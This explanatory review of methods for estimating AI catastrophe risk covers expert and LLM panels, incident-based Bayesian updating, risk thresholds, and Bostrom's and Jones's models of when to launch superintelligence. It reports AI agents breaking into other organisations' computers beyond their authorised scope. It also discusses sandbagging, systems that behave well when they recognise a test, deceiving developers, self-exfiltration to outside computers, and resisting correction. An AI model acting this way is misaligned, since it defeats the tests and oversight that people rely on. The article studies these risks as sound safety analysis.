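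P(harm) = P(the capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm occurs, if someone misuses it)

If the three probabilities are 20%, 10% and 1%, their product is 1 in 5,000. An assessor who could be wrong by a factor of three on each might be off by a factor of 27 on the product, so a wide range reflects what the assessor knows better than "0.02%" does. The assessor also records the assumptions behind each estimate and how much the answer would change if those assumptions were wrong.

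Wisakanto and colleagues also search for dangers more systematically than SaferAI, which picks a few scenarios in advance. Their assessors go through an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the parts of society it could affect. They ask how the system could cause harm by being good at something and by being bad at it. Murray and colleagues warn that this can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. The bands are also coarse, so two systems in the same band may differ severalfold in risk, and a safety measure that halves the risk may not move a system to a lower band.

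### Language models in place of the experts

A full expert panel takes months, and AI systems change faster than that. Lorenz and Fritz tested whether language models could replace the experts. They gave five copies of a model different roles, such as malware analyst or threat-intelligence officer. The five copies then answered in a Delphi process, and another copy summarised their answers between rounds.

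Nobody knows the true value of most quantities in a risk model, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panel on questions with known answers. They took the published scores of AI agents on three cybersecurity benchmarks, hid one score at a time and asked the panel to estimate it. For the two most advanced models in the test, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the estimates had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true scores and an average error of about 4.5 to 6 percentage points. Guessing the average of the other scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

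When the test was repeated without the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation became negative on two of the benchmarks, so the good results had depended on what the models knew about the agents. The models could in principle have memorised the scores, but two of the benchmarks came out after the models' training data ended.

In the test, models predict one AI's score from the scores of similar AIs, which is much easier than the real task of predicting, for example, how many criminals will take up ransomware. When Lorenz and Fritz put the questions from SaferAI's studies to the panels, the models' probabilities were close to those of the human experts, but their estimates of the numbers of attackers and attempts diverged. On the malware question, GPT-5.1 differed from one human panel by 5 points on average, much less than the two human panels differed from each other. Similarly,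 in SaferAI's own experiment, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of other quantities were up to 70% lower. In some cases, the human estimate of how much AI increases the total risk was more than ten times the simulated one.

One disagreement between the AI panels and the human experts came from a misunderstanding of the question. The briefing stated that 30% of ransomware victims pay a ransom and that the ransom paid is $550,000. The question was about the ransom paid, but four of the five panellists in each AI panel started from $165,000, the product of the two figures. Lorenz and Fritz found this by reading the models' reasons. When they reworded the question and ran it again, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median. Doing the same with human experts would have meant reconvening the panel.

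However, agreement among the five simulated experts is weak evidence, because they are closer to one expert asked five times than to five independent experts. After discussion, estimates from one model playing different roles differed by only 0.5 percentage points on average, while estimates from different models playing the same role still differed by 4.4 points. The ranges they gave were also too narrow, containing the true benchmark score only 39% to 80% of the time.

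Jackson and colleagues also raise the problem of circularity, since the systems estimating the risk are the same kind of system as those being assessed. This matters little for a question about ransom payments but much more for one about whether advanced AI would deceive its developers, because a system that would deceive them has a reason to answer no.

### Learning from incidents

Analysts can also learn from events that might have led to something worse, such as a failed pump in a reactor. The AI equivalent might be an agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) doing something its developers have not authorised.

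The standard calculation starts with a beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about a failure rate using two numbers, a and b. Its mean is a / (a + b). An analyst who expects about 1% of trials to fail might choose a = 1 and b = 99, which gives this belief the same weight as 100 earlier trials with one failure. After observing k failures in n further trials, the analyst adds the failures to a and the successes to b. The new mean is

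(a + k) / (a + b + n)

With 3 failures in 200 trials, the estimate rises from 1% to 4/300, or about 1.3%. The calculation also gives about a 90% chance that the rate lies between 0.5% and 2.6%.

In 2026 AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, disclosed that their own agents had acted outside their authorised scope, in some cases breaking into other organisations' computers during security tests. Outsiders can count the disclosed incidents as k in the formula, but they rarely know how many comparable runs ended without trouble, so they usually can't determine n. The table shows the estimated failure rate after three failures for an analyst who began at 1% and another who began at 10% (a = 1, b = 9).

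| Number of trials | Began at 1% | Began at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.3% | 13.3% |
| 200 | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| 2,000 | 0.19% | 0.20% |

If there were 2,000 trials, the two analysts nearly agree and should both be less worried than before, but if there were only 20, both should be more worried. The same three incidents can therefore raise or lower the estimated risk, depending on the number of trials, which perhaps only the company knows.

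It isn't obvious what counts as a trial. If a hundred copies of an agent work together and break into a computer, that could count as one failure or a hundred. The formula assumes that trials are independent, but copies of the same system working on the same task are not.

The systems also change. A developer that finds a dangerous behaviour will try to remove it, and its next model may be more capable and behave differently. An analyst can give old trials less weight, for example by counting each as half a trial, but has to guess what weight to use.

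Disclosure is also selective. Jackson and colleagues report that experts at their workshop worried that developers would publicise successes and leave out failures. If companies disclose only a third of their incidents, three disclosed incidents mean that nine occurred. Companies may also be more likely to disclose incidents that outsiders would have discovered anyway. Workshop participants discussed legal protection for companies that report in good faith, and a neutral body to collect the reports. NASA, the US space agency, plays this role in aviation by running a reporting system.

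Even a perfect count of smaller incidents would give only their rate. The chance of a catastrophe also depends on how often such an incident would lead to one. If 1.3% of trials end in an unauthorised break-in and one break-in in a thousand would lead to catastrophe, the risk is about 1 in 75,000 per trial. The one in a thousand is a guess, and counts of harmless break-ins can do little to support it when the next system may be far more capable.

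The incidents are better evidence about what can go wrong. Someone who had assumed that an agent would stay inside a security test now has to include its escape in the fault tree.

### Risk thresholds

A risk threshold is a level of estimated risk above which an activity is not allowed. Murray and colleagues cite the US aviation rule that failures which would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely must happen less than once in a billion flight hours. If 10,000 aircraft each flew 3,000 hours a year, a failure at that rate would happen about once every 33 years across the fleet.

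Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 safety goals, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people living nearby already face. If that risk is 1 in 2,000 a year, the limit on the added risk is 1 in 2 million a year.

Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that each combines probability estimates with fixed requirements for the most serious events. For example, a fixed requirement might be that a reactor must shut down safely after any single pump fails, however unlikely that failure is. Developers can't offer comparable guarantees for current AI, because they train it on data instead of designing its parts, and can't fully explain how it works. Safety decisions about AI would therefore have to depend more on probability estimates than they do in nuclear power, with much less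 evidence behind those estimates.

AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead of risk estimates. Their safety frameworks call for precautions, such as stronger security or a pause in deployment, when a system reaches a certain level of ability. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) attributes this partly to the lack of reliable risk estimates. Capabilities are easier to measure than risk, but the frameworks often define the thresholds in words. Jackson and colleagues give the example of "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons, which two assessors could easily interpret differently.

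The European Union's Code of Practice calls on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to model and estimate systemic risks, including loss of control, using "state of the art" methods. It doesn't define these methods, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what they are. A California law, SB 53, requires developers to assess risks of events that could kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, but it sets no numerical limit on the probability of such events.

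*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes two ways to use a risk threshold. A company can compare its estimate of a system's risk with the threshold before deploying the system. Or it can use a risk model once to work out which capability would raise the risk to the threshold, and then test only for that capability. The second way needs fewer risk estimates, but the capability limit goes out of date when attackers or defences change.

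Missing scenarios are a problem for either use. Suppose the limit is $1 billion of expected damage a year and SaferAI's nine scenarios add up to $800 million. The system seems to pass, but the total leaves out every attack the team did not model. Workshop participants thought that many current methods give only a lower bound on the risk. Such a bound can show that a system exceeds the limit but not that it stays within it.

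A more basic objection is that thresholds leave out benefits, and Kaplan and Garrick would call no risk acceptable without benefits. For example, a rule that forbids every operation with a risk of death above 5% would deny surgery to some patients who should have it.

Regulators can reply that they consider the benefits when they set the threshold. People accept a small risk of air crashes because they want to fly, and regulators don't need to weigh the benefits of flying again for each new aircraft. A fixed limit also stops a company with billions at stake from deciding, each time, that the benefits of its own product justify the danger to everybody else. A threshold can also trigger milder measures than a ban. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung suggest that a company that exceeds it could be required to notify its board or a regulator, or to do further tests.

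This reply works well when the products are similar, but less well for superintelligence. The possible benefits of superintelligence are much larger than those of an ordinary AI product, and delaying it would lead to deaths if it could cure diseases. A threshold suited to a chatbot could therefore be far too strict for it. The same threshold could also be far too lenient, because the damage could include extinction. To choose the right threshold, a government would have to compare the benefits and risks of launching with those of waiting, which it had hoped to avoid by using a threshold.

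### How much carries over to superintelligence

Murray and colleagues think their method should also work for loss of control, because it too involves an actor, a series of steps and measurable harm. This is plausible for some cases, such as an AI agent copying itself to outside computers. The agent would have to gain access to its own files, move them without being noticed and find somewhere to run. Engineers could test a system's ability at each step.

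Other parts of the method have no obvious replacement. The baseline for ransomware comes from years of attacks without AI, but loss of control has no such baseline because it can't happen without AI. MITRE ATT&CK lists tactics that human hackers have used, and Jackson and colleagues know of no equivalent for loss of control. Any such list would probably be incomplete, since a superintelligence could find tactics that nobody had thought of.

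The benchmarks also can't measure ability beyond their hardest tasks. SaferAI's highest level is an AI that can solve every task, so a system that barely manages this and a superintelligence would get the same risk estimate. Harder tasks would help only until people could no longer write and grade them.

A system might also do worse on tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Every quantity tied to a benchmark would then be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that the probability of sandbagging would matter more than any other number in a risk model that included it. Evidence about safeguards has a similar weakness. Machine unlearning, for example, removes dangerous knowledge from a trained model, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved how far developers can rely on the removal to last.

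The hardest problem is validation. An insurer can compare its flood model with records of floods, but Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can check a model of AI catastrophe this way, since its purpose is to help prevent the events that would test it. Parts of a model can still be tested. In an uplift study, researchers compare how well novices with access to an AI and novices without it perform the same task. SaferAI wants to publish predictions before the results of such studies come out. One of its ransomware models also predicts that attacks per group will rise substantially once AI can solve all of BountyBench. The rise should be large enough for security companies to notice, so if it doesn't happen, something in the model is wrong.

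A model that predicted ransomware well would provide only modest evidence about superintelligence, because it wouldn't address the hardest questions, such as whether a superintelligence would resist correction. Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models with different assumptions and looking for conclusions they share. Two models' estimates of the expected damage might differ tenfold, but if one safeguard reduced the damage more than another in both models, a government with money for only one could use that result to choose. The shared result would be weak evidence, though, if both models had left out the same route to catastrophe.

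## Models of when to launch superintelligence

To compare launching a superintelligence with waiting, an analyst has to measure the gains and losses of both in the same unit. Bostrom uses the expected remaining years of life of people alive now. He first compares launching at once with never launching, then asks how long it is worth waiting while safety research reduces the risk.

### Now or never

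Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and would have 1,400 after a successful launch. Suppose the launch kills everyone with probability x. People can then expect (1 − x) × 1,400 more years if it goes ahead, which is more than 40 if

x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

If superintelligence extended the remaining 40 years only to 60, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

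The general rule uses hazard rates. Let m0 be the yearly risk of death before the launch and m1 the risk after a successful one, so that life expectancies are 1/m0 and 1/m1. Let q0 and q1 be weights for the quality of life before and after. Launching raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

x < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0).

If life after the launch is twice as good, the 33% limit rises to 67%, but the 97% limit rises only to 98.6%, because the extra years already account for nearly all the value.

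Bostrom told a reader that the model shows launching would increase life expectancy at any risk up to 97%, not that such a risk is acceptable. The model assumes that everybody gets the new treatments. If only a tenth of people got them and the rest kept their 40 years, the average after a successful launch would be 176 years and the 97% limit would fall to 77%. Death is the worst outcome in the model, but several readers worried more about a superintelligence that served a few powerful people and left everyone else at their mercy.

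### Waiting for safer technology

Now suppose that the risk falls as safety research advances. If it is p0 today and falls at a continuous rate g, a launch after T years carries a risk of p0·e^(−gT). With equal quality of life before and after, the expected remaining years are

E(T) = (1 − e^(−m0·T)) / m0 + e^(−m0·T) × (1 − p0·e^(−gT)) / m1.

The first term counts the years people live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of living to see the launch by the chance that it goes well and by the life expectancy afterwards. Setting the derivative to zero gives the level of risk at which to launch:

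p* = (m0 − m1) / (g + m0).

If quality of life differs, m1 in the numerator becomes (q0/q1) × m1. When today's risk is already at or below p*, the best time to launch is now. Otherwise the best wait is ln(p0/p*)/g years. Starting from a 50% risk, the formula gives:

| Rate g | Fall in risk per year | Risk at which to launch | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 69% | None |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 19% | 9.5 years |
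| 0.5 | 39% | 4.6% | 4.8 years |
| 2 | 86% | 1.2% | 1.9 years |

This agrees with Bostrom's appendix, except that his tables give progress as the share of the risk removed each year. His "50% a year" is a continuous rate of 0.69, for which he gets a wait of 3.9 years. One entry in his main table, for a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, gives a wait of 14.3 years, but the formula gives about 31.4, as a reader also calculated.

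The effects of waiting one year explain the pattern. At a 50% risk and g = 0.01, waiting a year lowers the risk by about half a percentage point. But one person in 40 dies during that year and loses a 50% chance of a very long life, an average loss of about 1.25 points, so launching is better. At g = 0.1, the same year lowers the risk by almost 5 points, so waiting is better. Each further year lowers the risk by less than the one before, and at p* the reduction no longer outweighs the loss from deaths.

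The wait is also short when progress is very fast, because the risk soon becomes too small to be worth reducing further. Waits are longest at intermediate rates of progress. For an initial risk of 50%, the longest wait is just under ten years, at a rate of about 0.08, so this version of the model does not support a delay of several decades at that initial risk. Such delays require both a very high initial risk and slow progress. For an initial risk of 99%, Bostrom finds that it is best to wait 58 years if progress is 0.1% a year, and never to launch if there is no progress.

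Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) has a similar structure. As Bostrom summarises it, the model weighs the background risk that builds up during a delay against the one-off risk of the launch. If T is the length of the delay, m is the background hazard rate and S is the chance that a launch after that delay goes safely, the chance of surviving both risks is e^(−mT) × S. This is highest when S is growing at the proportional rate m. Bostrom's rule reduces to the same condition if life after the launch is so valuable that the years before it hardly count. However, Bostrom's background hazard is an individual's risk of dying, whereas he describes Binder's model as impersonal, so its background hazard is a risk to humanity as a whole.

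### Discounting, quality of life and risk aversion

People may care less about years that are further away, which Bostrom models with a discount rate of 3% a year. At that rate, a life expectancy of 40 more years counts as about 18 years, and one of 1,400 counts as about 33. The highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching therefore falls from 97% to 44%.

He then assumes that life after the launch is twice as good as life now, and finally adds risk aversion with γ = 0.26. The waits below are all for an initial risk of 50%.

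| Model | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 3% discount rate | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Also twice the quality of life | Launch now | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| Also risk aversion | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

The choice of values barely affects the launch date if safety improves quickly, but can move it by almost three decades if safety improves by 1% a year. Bostrom is right that his main pattern holds under these changes, but someone who expects slow progress can't rely on any one row.

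The better life would be after the launch, the earlier the best launch date, but only up to a point. With a 3% discount rate and a risk that falls by 10% a year, even an infinitely good future would justify an immediate launch only if the initial risk were below about 34%. Above that level, waiting gives a better chance of reaching that future.

A higher discount rate normally favours a later launch, because most of the extra years of life are far away. But it can favour an earlier launch if life would be better afterwards, because an impatient person dislikes waiting for the improvement. With a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year and equal quality of life before and after the launch, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years. If life after the launch is twice as good, the same change shortens the wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years.

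The risk at the best time to launch is still high by ordinary standards. In the model with all three adjustments, if the initial risk is 50% or more and falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the risk has dropped to about 21%.

### A pause once the system exists

So far the model allows a launch at any time and has safety improve at a steady rate. Bostrom also considers a version with two phases. Phase 1 lasts until a system capable of superintelligence exists, and Phase 2 is a deliberate pause between building the system and launching it. He expects the fastest progress at the start of Phase 2, when researchers can study the actual system and use it to help them. After that they run out of easy improvements. In one of his schedules, progress in Phase 2 goes as follows:

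| Period of the pause | Fall in risk | Share of the risk left at the end |
|---|---|---|
| First 3.6 months | 70% a year | 70% |
| Next year | 25% a year | 52% |
| Next 5 years | 5% a year | 40% |
| Later | 2% a year | Falls slowly |

Suppose the system will exist in five years, the initial risk is 50%, and safety work reduces it by 5% a year until then. The risk will be about 39% when the system arrives. The best pause is 1.3 years, which lowers the risk to about 20%.

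Across Bostrom's eight scenarios, the recommended pauses cluster at 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years, the points where progress slows in his schedule. They are short largely because he assumes that the fast progress ends early. If it lasted three years in the example above, the best pause would probably be about three years too. Nobody has measured how long the fast progress would last, since the system doesn't exist.

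When Bostrom also lets the developers choose how fast to build the system, the best plan in the model is often to hurry. Suppose the initial risk is 20% and the system would normally arrive in 20 years, with safety improving by 5% a year until then. The best plan is then to build it immediately and pause for 1.3 years, because a year of studying the real system reduces the risk more than a year of preparing for it. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice depends on the assumption that hurrying does not itself make the system more dangerous. In the fault-tree example, by contrast, haste raised three of the six probabilities.

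The best length for the pause also depends on how dangerous life is in the meantime. If AI systems just short of superintelligence made it easier to start wars or build bioweapons, the pause should be shorter. If medicine improved, it should be longer. For example, if people became confident that treatments available within five years would cut the death rate from ageing by 90%, postponing the launch for 50 years would expose them to about as much risk of death as a delay of less than ten years does now. A reader objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely such treatments are without superintelligence, although he admits that they could change the answer considerably. Bostrom replied that research on ageing has progressed slowly so far. He added that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he considers another reason to pause as late as possible.

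### Tests that turn the date into a policy

Waiting can also reveal how dangerous a particular system is. In another version of the model, the developers don't know the system's initial risk, which is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, for an average of 50%. They run a test every time safety work has reduced the risk by another fifth, and a system whose current risk is r fails the test with probability r.

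By Bayes' theorem, a pass at the start would lower the average risk from 50% to about 20%, and a failure would raise it to about 80%. The developers should therefore follow a policy of launching early if the system keeps passing and waiting if it fails, rather than fix a launch date in advance.

Compared with the best fixed pause, testing can lengthen or shorten the average wait. In one scenario it lengthens the wait from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. Testing increases expected utility in all eight scenarios, but never by more than 3.6%. Bostrom attributes these small gains partly to his assumption that the tests are infrequent and not very sensitive.

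The tests in the model may still be better than real ones. A dangerous system that recognised a test and behaved well on purpose would pass, and the developers would then launch sooner because of a worthless result. Bostrom's own caution is that the people in charge must be willing to let the results change their decision.

### Who benefits from an earlier launch

The best time to launch differs widely between people, because many have far more or less than the average 40 years left to live. With g = 0.1 and an initial risk of 50%, the simple formula implies that someone with 10 years left should accept a launch almost at once, at a risk of about 50%, while someone with 60 years left should wait 13 years, until the risk is about 14%. People whose lives are poor or painful also have less to lose and more to gain.

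Prioritarian ethical views give extra weight to benefits for the worse off. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch because the old and the sick cannot wait for better odds. He thinks that poverty also strengthens the case for an early launch, because people in poor countries have fewer years left on average, even though their populations are younger.

The conclusion would be different if a life were complete at about 70. Living to 1,400 would then add little, apart from any improvement in quality, and an early launch would mainly endanger the young, who have not yet had their 70 years. Bostrom thinks people who hold this view confuse age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. These answers suggest that people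 still value life well past 70, but they are weak evidence about the value of a thousand more years.

### What people actually want

The statistician Haggstrom objects in *Full speed ahead!* that years of life are a poor measure of what people want. He writes that an average person, if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would think the question mad rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. He also thinks that a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone launches a superintelligence, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

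Haggstrom is guessing how people would answer, and they might answer differently if they or their parents were dying. But if most people did reject the gamble, Bostrom's model would have a serious problem. It counts only existing people because their interests matter, yet many of them want their grandchildren to have children and humanity to continue. Bostrom argues that people's concern for their living relatives roughly cancels out, because the young also want their parents to live longer, but that argument doesn't apply to descendants who have not been born.

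Replying to similar objections from readers, Bostrom accepted that people have such preferences. He wrote that he would not endorse the person-affecting view overall, but that its implications are worth working out because it could be part of a more complicated and more plausible view. He also denied that his analysis takes the decision away from anyone, just as calculating the odds of an operation does not take the choice away from the patient.

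Haggstrom calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown reckless advice as merely the result of a calculation. The charge is partly unfair, since Bostrom states the restriction in his title and writes that the analysis does not by itself support any policy. But he also condenses his findings into practical advice, which a hurried policymaker is more likely to remember than the restriction.

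### Counting future people

Bostrom's earlier work mostly took the impersonal view. He recalls that *Astronomical Waste* (2003) showed that even very long delays can be worthwhile on that view if they reduce the risk of extinction. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth 10 million years of that future. A thousand-year delay to achieve that cut would be well worthwhile, provided that nothing else destroyed humanity in the meantime.

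The two views can share a formula. On the impersonal view, the cost of waiting is the risk that something else wipes out humanity, and the deaths of individuals count for very little beside it. If that risk were 0.1% a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, and the initial risk from superintelligence were 50%, the best waits would be:

| Whose survival counts | Yearly hazard | Wait if g = 0.1 | Wait if g = 0.01 |
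|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 2.5% | 9.5 years | None |
| Humanity | 0.1% | 39 years | 170 years |

With slow progress the two views give opposite advice, even though they agree on every fact about the technology.

Many people hold a view somewhere in between. A reader of Bostrom's paper recalculated the waits for people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the selfish optimum is to wait 8 months, which gives a life expectancy of 1,120 years. Waiting 11 years still gives 1,008 years, and it reduces the risk at launch from about 19% to about 6%. Life expectancy changes slowly around its peak, so existing people can greatly reduce the risk of extinction by giving up a fairly small part of their own life expectancy. Even a modest concern for future people would therefore lengthen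 the short waits considerably.

The same reader also pointed out that, in the model, a 20% risk that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 20% of people, because the expected loss of life is the same. Anyone who cares about future people should prefer the second option, since it leaves survivors to rebuild, yet almost everyone would call that option monstrous. Bostrom replied that there may be moral reasons to treat killing a random group of people differently from allowing a technology to develop, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. He added that a lottery of this kind gives everyone equal chances but very unequal outcomes.

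### Would the launch ever come?

One objection is that the model would postpone the launch forever. Suppose it recommends waiting three years. A year later the average person still has 40 years to live, because new people have been born, so the model should again recommend waiting three years.

This overlooks the fall in risk. The rule is to launch when the risk reaches p*, which depends only on the death rates, the quality of life and the speed of safety progress. If these stay the same and the risk falls as expected, a planner who recalculates after a year will get a wait of two years.

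The launch can still be postponed repeatedly if the expected progress never comes. A planner who starts at a 50% risk and expects g = 0.1 will wait 9.5 years. If the risk is still 50% a year later and the planner still expects g = 0.1, the wait will again be 9.5 years. The remedy is to revise g. A planner who concluded that it was only 0.01 would launch at once, so in this model a failure of safety research leads to an earlier launch.

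Risk aversion leaves a smaller loophole, which can lead a planner to postpone launch repeatedly. When the risk is 20% and barely falling, the optimal wait in the risk-averse version is 3.1 days, because the first days of further life are worth the most. A planner who recalculates three days later, counting only the life still to come, will get about three days again. Sticking to the original plan avoids this.

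Bostrom describes two other ways a delay could become indefinite. People may put off a frightening step each time the date arrives. Or the decision may always rest with people who are neither old nor sick and so have reason to wait for decades, by which time a new group with the same reasons would have replaced them. But in the simple model, even a permanently young group would launch once the risk had fallen far enough, so this second mechanism also needs slow progress or a change of mind. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, unless a single developer or an international body controlled the timing.

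### The speed of safety progress

The weakest input is g, the rate at which research reduces the probability of catastrophe. An analyst can look up death rates and can at least ask people about their attitude to risk, but has no record from which to estimate g, because the catastrophe has never happened. The model also assumes that the reduction depends only on time, although g would be different if governments doubled funding for safety research during the delay than if the researchers lost their jobs.

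Mistakes about g are not equally costly in both directions. Suppose that the initial risk is 50% and that g is either 0.01 or 0.1. In the undiscounted model, the two plans give these life expectancies:

| | g is really 0.01 | g is really 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 700 years | 700 years |
| Wait 9.5 years | 611 years | 899 years |

Waiting by mistake reduces life expectancy by 89 years, while launching too early reduces it by 199. In the model, someone who thinks slow and faster research progress are equally likely should therefore wait. It would be better still to wait a year or two and see whether the research is making progress. If progress proves slow, a two-year wait reduces life expectancy by only about 19 years. Launching immediately is best only for someone who is fairly sure that progress will be slow.

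### Pauses in practice

A pause that governments or companies could carry out would differ from the ideal pause in a model. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. It might come too early and discredit later warnings. It might push AI development into secret programmes, or into the military if national security were exempt. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI advanced explosively when the pause ended. A temporary ban might also become permanent, or require enforcement that led towards totalitarianism.

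A reader replied that several of these describe a pause that fails, so they aren't arguments against one that succeeds. That is true, but a government considering a pause can't know beforehand whether it will succeed, so it has to include the chance of failure in its estimate. Bostrom gives no probabilities for any of these, and he acknowledges that a campaign could also do good, for example by increasing funds for safety research.

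Bostrom compares three ways of pausing. The leading developer could pause and use up its lead over its rivals, which needs no new regulator and ends automatically when they catch up. A government could impose a moratorium, which could last longer but might continue after it is no longer useful. Or countries could agree on a prohibition, which would prevent the work from moving abroad only if they enforced it strictly. Bostrom prefers the first, but he notes that any developer's lead is now only a few months. That is enough for his 3.6-month pause but probably too little for the 1.3-year pause that is often optimal in his model.

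Developers did pause some training in 2026, mostly for weeks. OpenAI announced in August that it had stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked another company, Hugging Face. In September it paused training of its most capable models again, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that it had shelved the release of a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

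None of the systems was a superintelligence, so these pauses belong to Phase 1 of Bostrom's model, where he sees the least value in waiting. They resemble his testing policy more than his fixed pauses, because the companies stopped when something went wrong and required better safeguards before continuing. They are also some evidence that developers will delay a release because of bad results, at least when the delay is short.

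Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. Earlier that year, Haggstrom had feared that Bostrom's paper would encourage Amodei to press ahead at full speed. In the model's terms, independent evaluators could make it harder for a company to ignore a failed test. Coordination could make longer pauses possible, because a developer could wait 1.3 years without expecting rivals to overtake it after a few months.

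## Economic models of growth, extinction risk and safety spending

Bostrom measured the benefit of a launch in years of life. Economists more often start from consumption, the goods and services people can afford, and ask how much risk of extinction faster growth would justify. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones answers this question with a model simple enough to solve by hand.

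### How long to run a dangerous AI

Jones supposes that AI raises growth to 10% a year, five times the usual American rate, but that each year of running it carries a 1% risk of killing everyone. He admits that the 1% is made up. Society chooses how many years to run the AI, and consumption then stays at the level it has reached. In the model, all the growth and risk arrive at once, so a "year" measures how intensively society uses the AI.

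Let G be the growth rate, δ the yearly risk and c consumption per person. One more year brings a benefit of G × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the utility of a little extra consumption. It costs δ × u(c), because with probability δ people lose the whole utility of being alive. Society should stop when the two are equal:

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = G / δ.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones takes a 40-year-old American with 40 years left, whose life is worth about $10 million by the usual estimates. That comes to $250,000 a year, or about six times average consumption.

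With log utility, the value of a year of life is 6 + log c, where c is consumption relative to today's. Society should run the AI until this value equals growth divided by the yearly risk of extinction. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, that ratio is 10, so society should stop when log c reaches 4. Consumption is then e⁴, or about 55 times as high as today, which takes 40 years. Over that time, society accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2%, the ratio is only 5. A year of life is already worth 6, so society should never run the AI.

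Risk aversion changes the answer as much as the yearly risk does. Jones gives results for yearly risks of 1% and 2%, and his formulas give the other rows:

| Yearly risk | Total risk accepted, log utility (γ = 1) | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 61% | 2.6% | 1.4% |
| 0.5% | 50% | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| 1% | 33% | 4.4% | 2.4% |
| 1.5% | 10% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With log utility, society accepts more total risk when the AI is safer, because it runs the AI for so much longer (940 years in the top row). The total risk approaches 63% as the yearly risk approaches zero. The total never exceeds about 5.4% at γ = 2 or about 2.9% at γ = 3, however fast the growth and however small the yearly risk.

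The difference comes from how much additional consumption can raise utility. At γ = 2, Jones's utility function is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and can't go above 7. Even infinite consumption would raise utility by only a sixth, while extinction would reduce it to zero. Log utility has no upper limit, so a rich enough future can compensate for almost any risk.

### Longer lives

Jones's second model has a single decision. Society either adopts the AI permanently, with a one-time risk of extinction, or never does. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. He adds up everyone's utility over all future years, discounted at an effective rate of 1% a year. The highest risks worth accepting are:

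| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In a talk in August 2025, Jones summarised the cutoff as "2% or less" for γ of 2 or 3, but his tables support this only for γ = 3. For γ = 2, they give 4% to 5%.

In the row for γ = 2, a future without AI scores 325 in Jones's formula, and one with AI and 10% growth scores 341.7. The gamble is therefore worth taking if the chance of survival is above 325/341.7, or 95.1%. If AI also halves mortality, the score rises to 458, so a 71% chance of survival is enough.

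Lower mortality is so valuable because the limit on utility does not apply to it. The 1% discount rate and the 1% death rate reduce the weight of future years by 2% a year, so the future counts as 1/0.02 = 50 years. Halving mortality lowers the rate to 1.5%, and the future then counts as about 67 years. Even without growth in consumption, that gain would justify up to a 25% risk of losing everything. If AI cut mortality to the 0.07% a year that Bostrom assumes, the cutoff for γ = 2 would be about 50%. Much of the gap between Jones's cautious results and Bostrom's 97% therefore depends on whether AI cures ageing, and most of the rest comes from discounting.

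Without medical gains, less discounting favours caution, since extinction would destroy more of what people care about. When Jones lowers the effective discount rate to −0.45%, the cutoff for infinite consumption at γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves mortality, the same change raises the cutoff from 30% to 91%. This rise depends partly on how he treats population. The birth rate stays the same while deaths fall, so the population grows faster forever, and his total counts every additional person as a benefit. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year, Jones finds that doubling lifespans would justify a risk of up to 50%.

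### Changing the assumptions

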